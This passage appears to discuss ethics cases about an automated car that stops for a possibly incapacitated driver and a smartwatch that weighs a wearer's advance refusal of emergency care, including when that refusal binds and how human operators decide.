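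In case B, humans make the decision in advance, when the designers and the regulator agree on how long the car waits and how it stops. Once it has stopped, an operator can speak to the driver through the car and decide whether to send an ambulance. If the driver was only looking for something on the passenger seat, she takes the wheel and loses a few seconds. The carmaker should still report the false alarm, so the regulator can count how often this happens.

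In case C, the watch should pass the refusal to a human operator, because software is bad at determining whether a document covers a particular event. The refusal covers this event, so the operator does not send an ambulance. If the refusal were narrower or unclear, he could still send one.

If she wrote the refusal so that others could not prevent her suicide, whether it holds depends on when she wrote it. A refusal she wrote long before, while she was well, still rules out the exception. If she wrote it an hour before the danger arose, a clinician could doubt the refusal for the same reasons they could doubt the plan, and should handle it like case A.

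In case C, if the watch registers a hard fall as a collapse and the operator makes no call, nothing happens. But if the operator misreads the wearer's narrow refusal as a general one, she may die of something she wanted treated. Asking her to confirm the refusal each year would reduce that risk.
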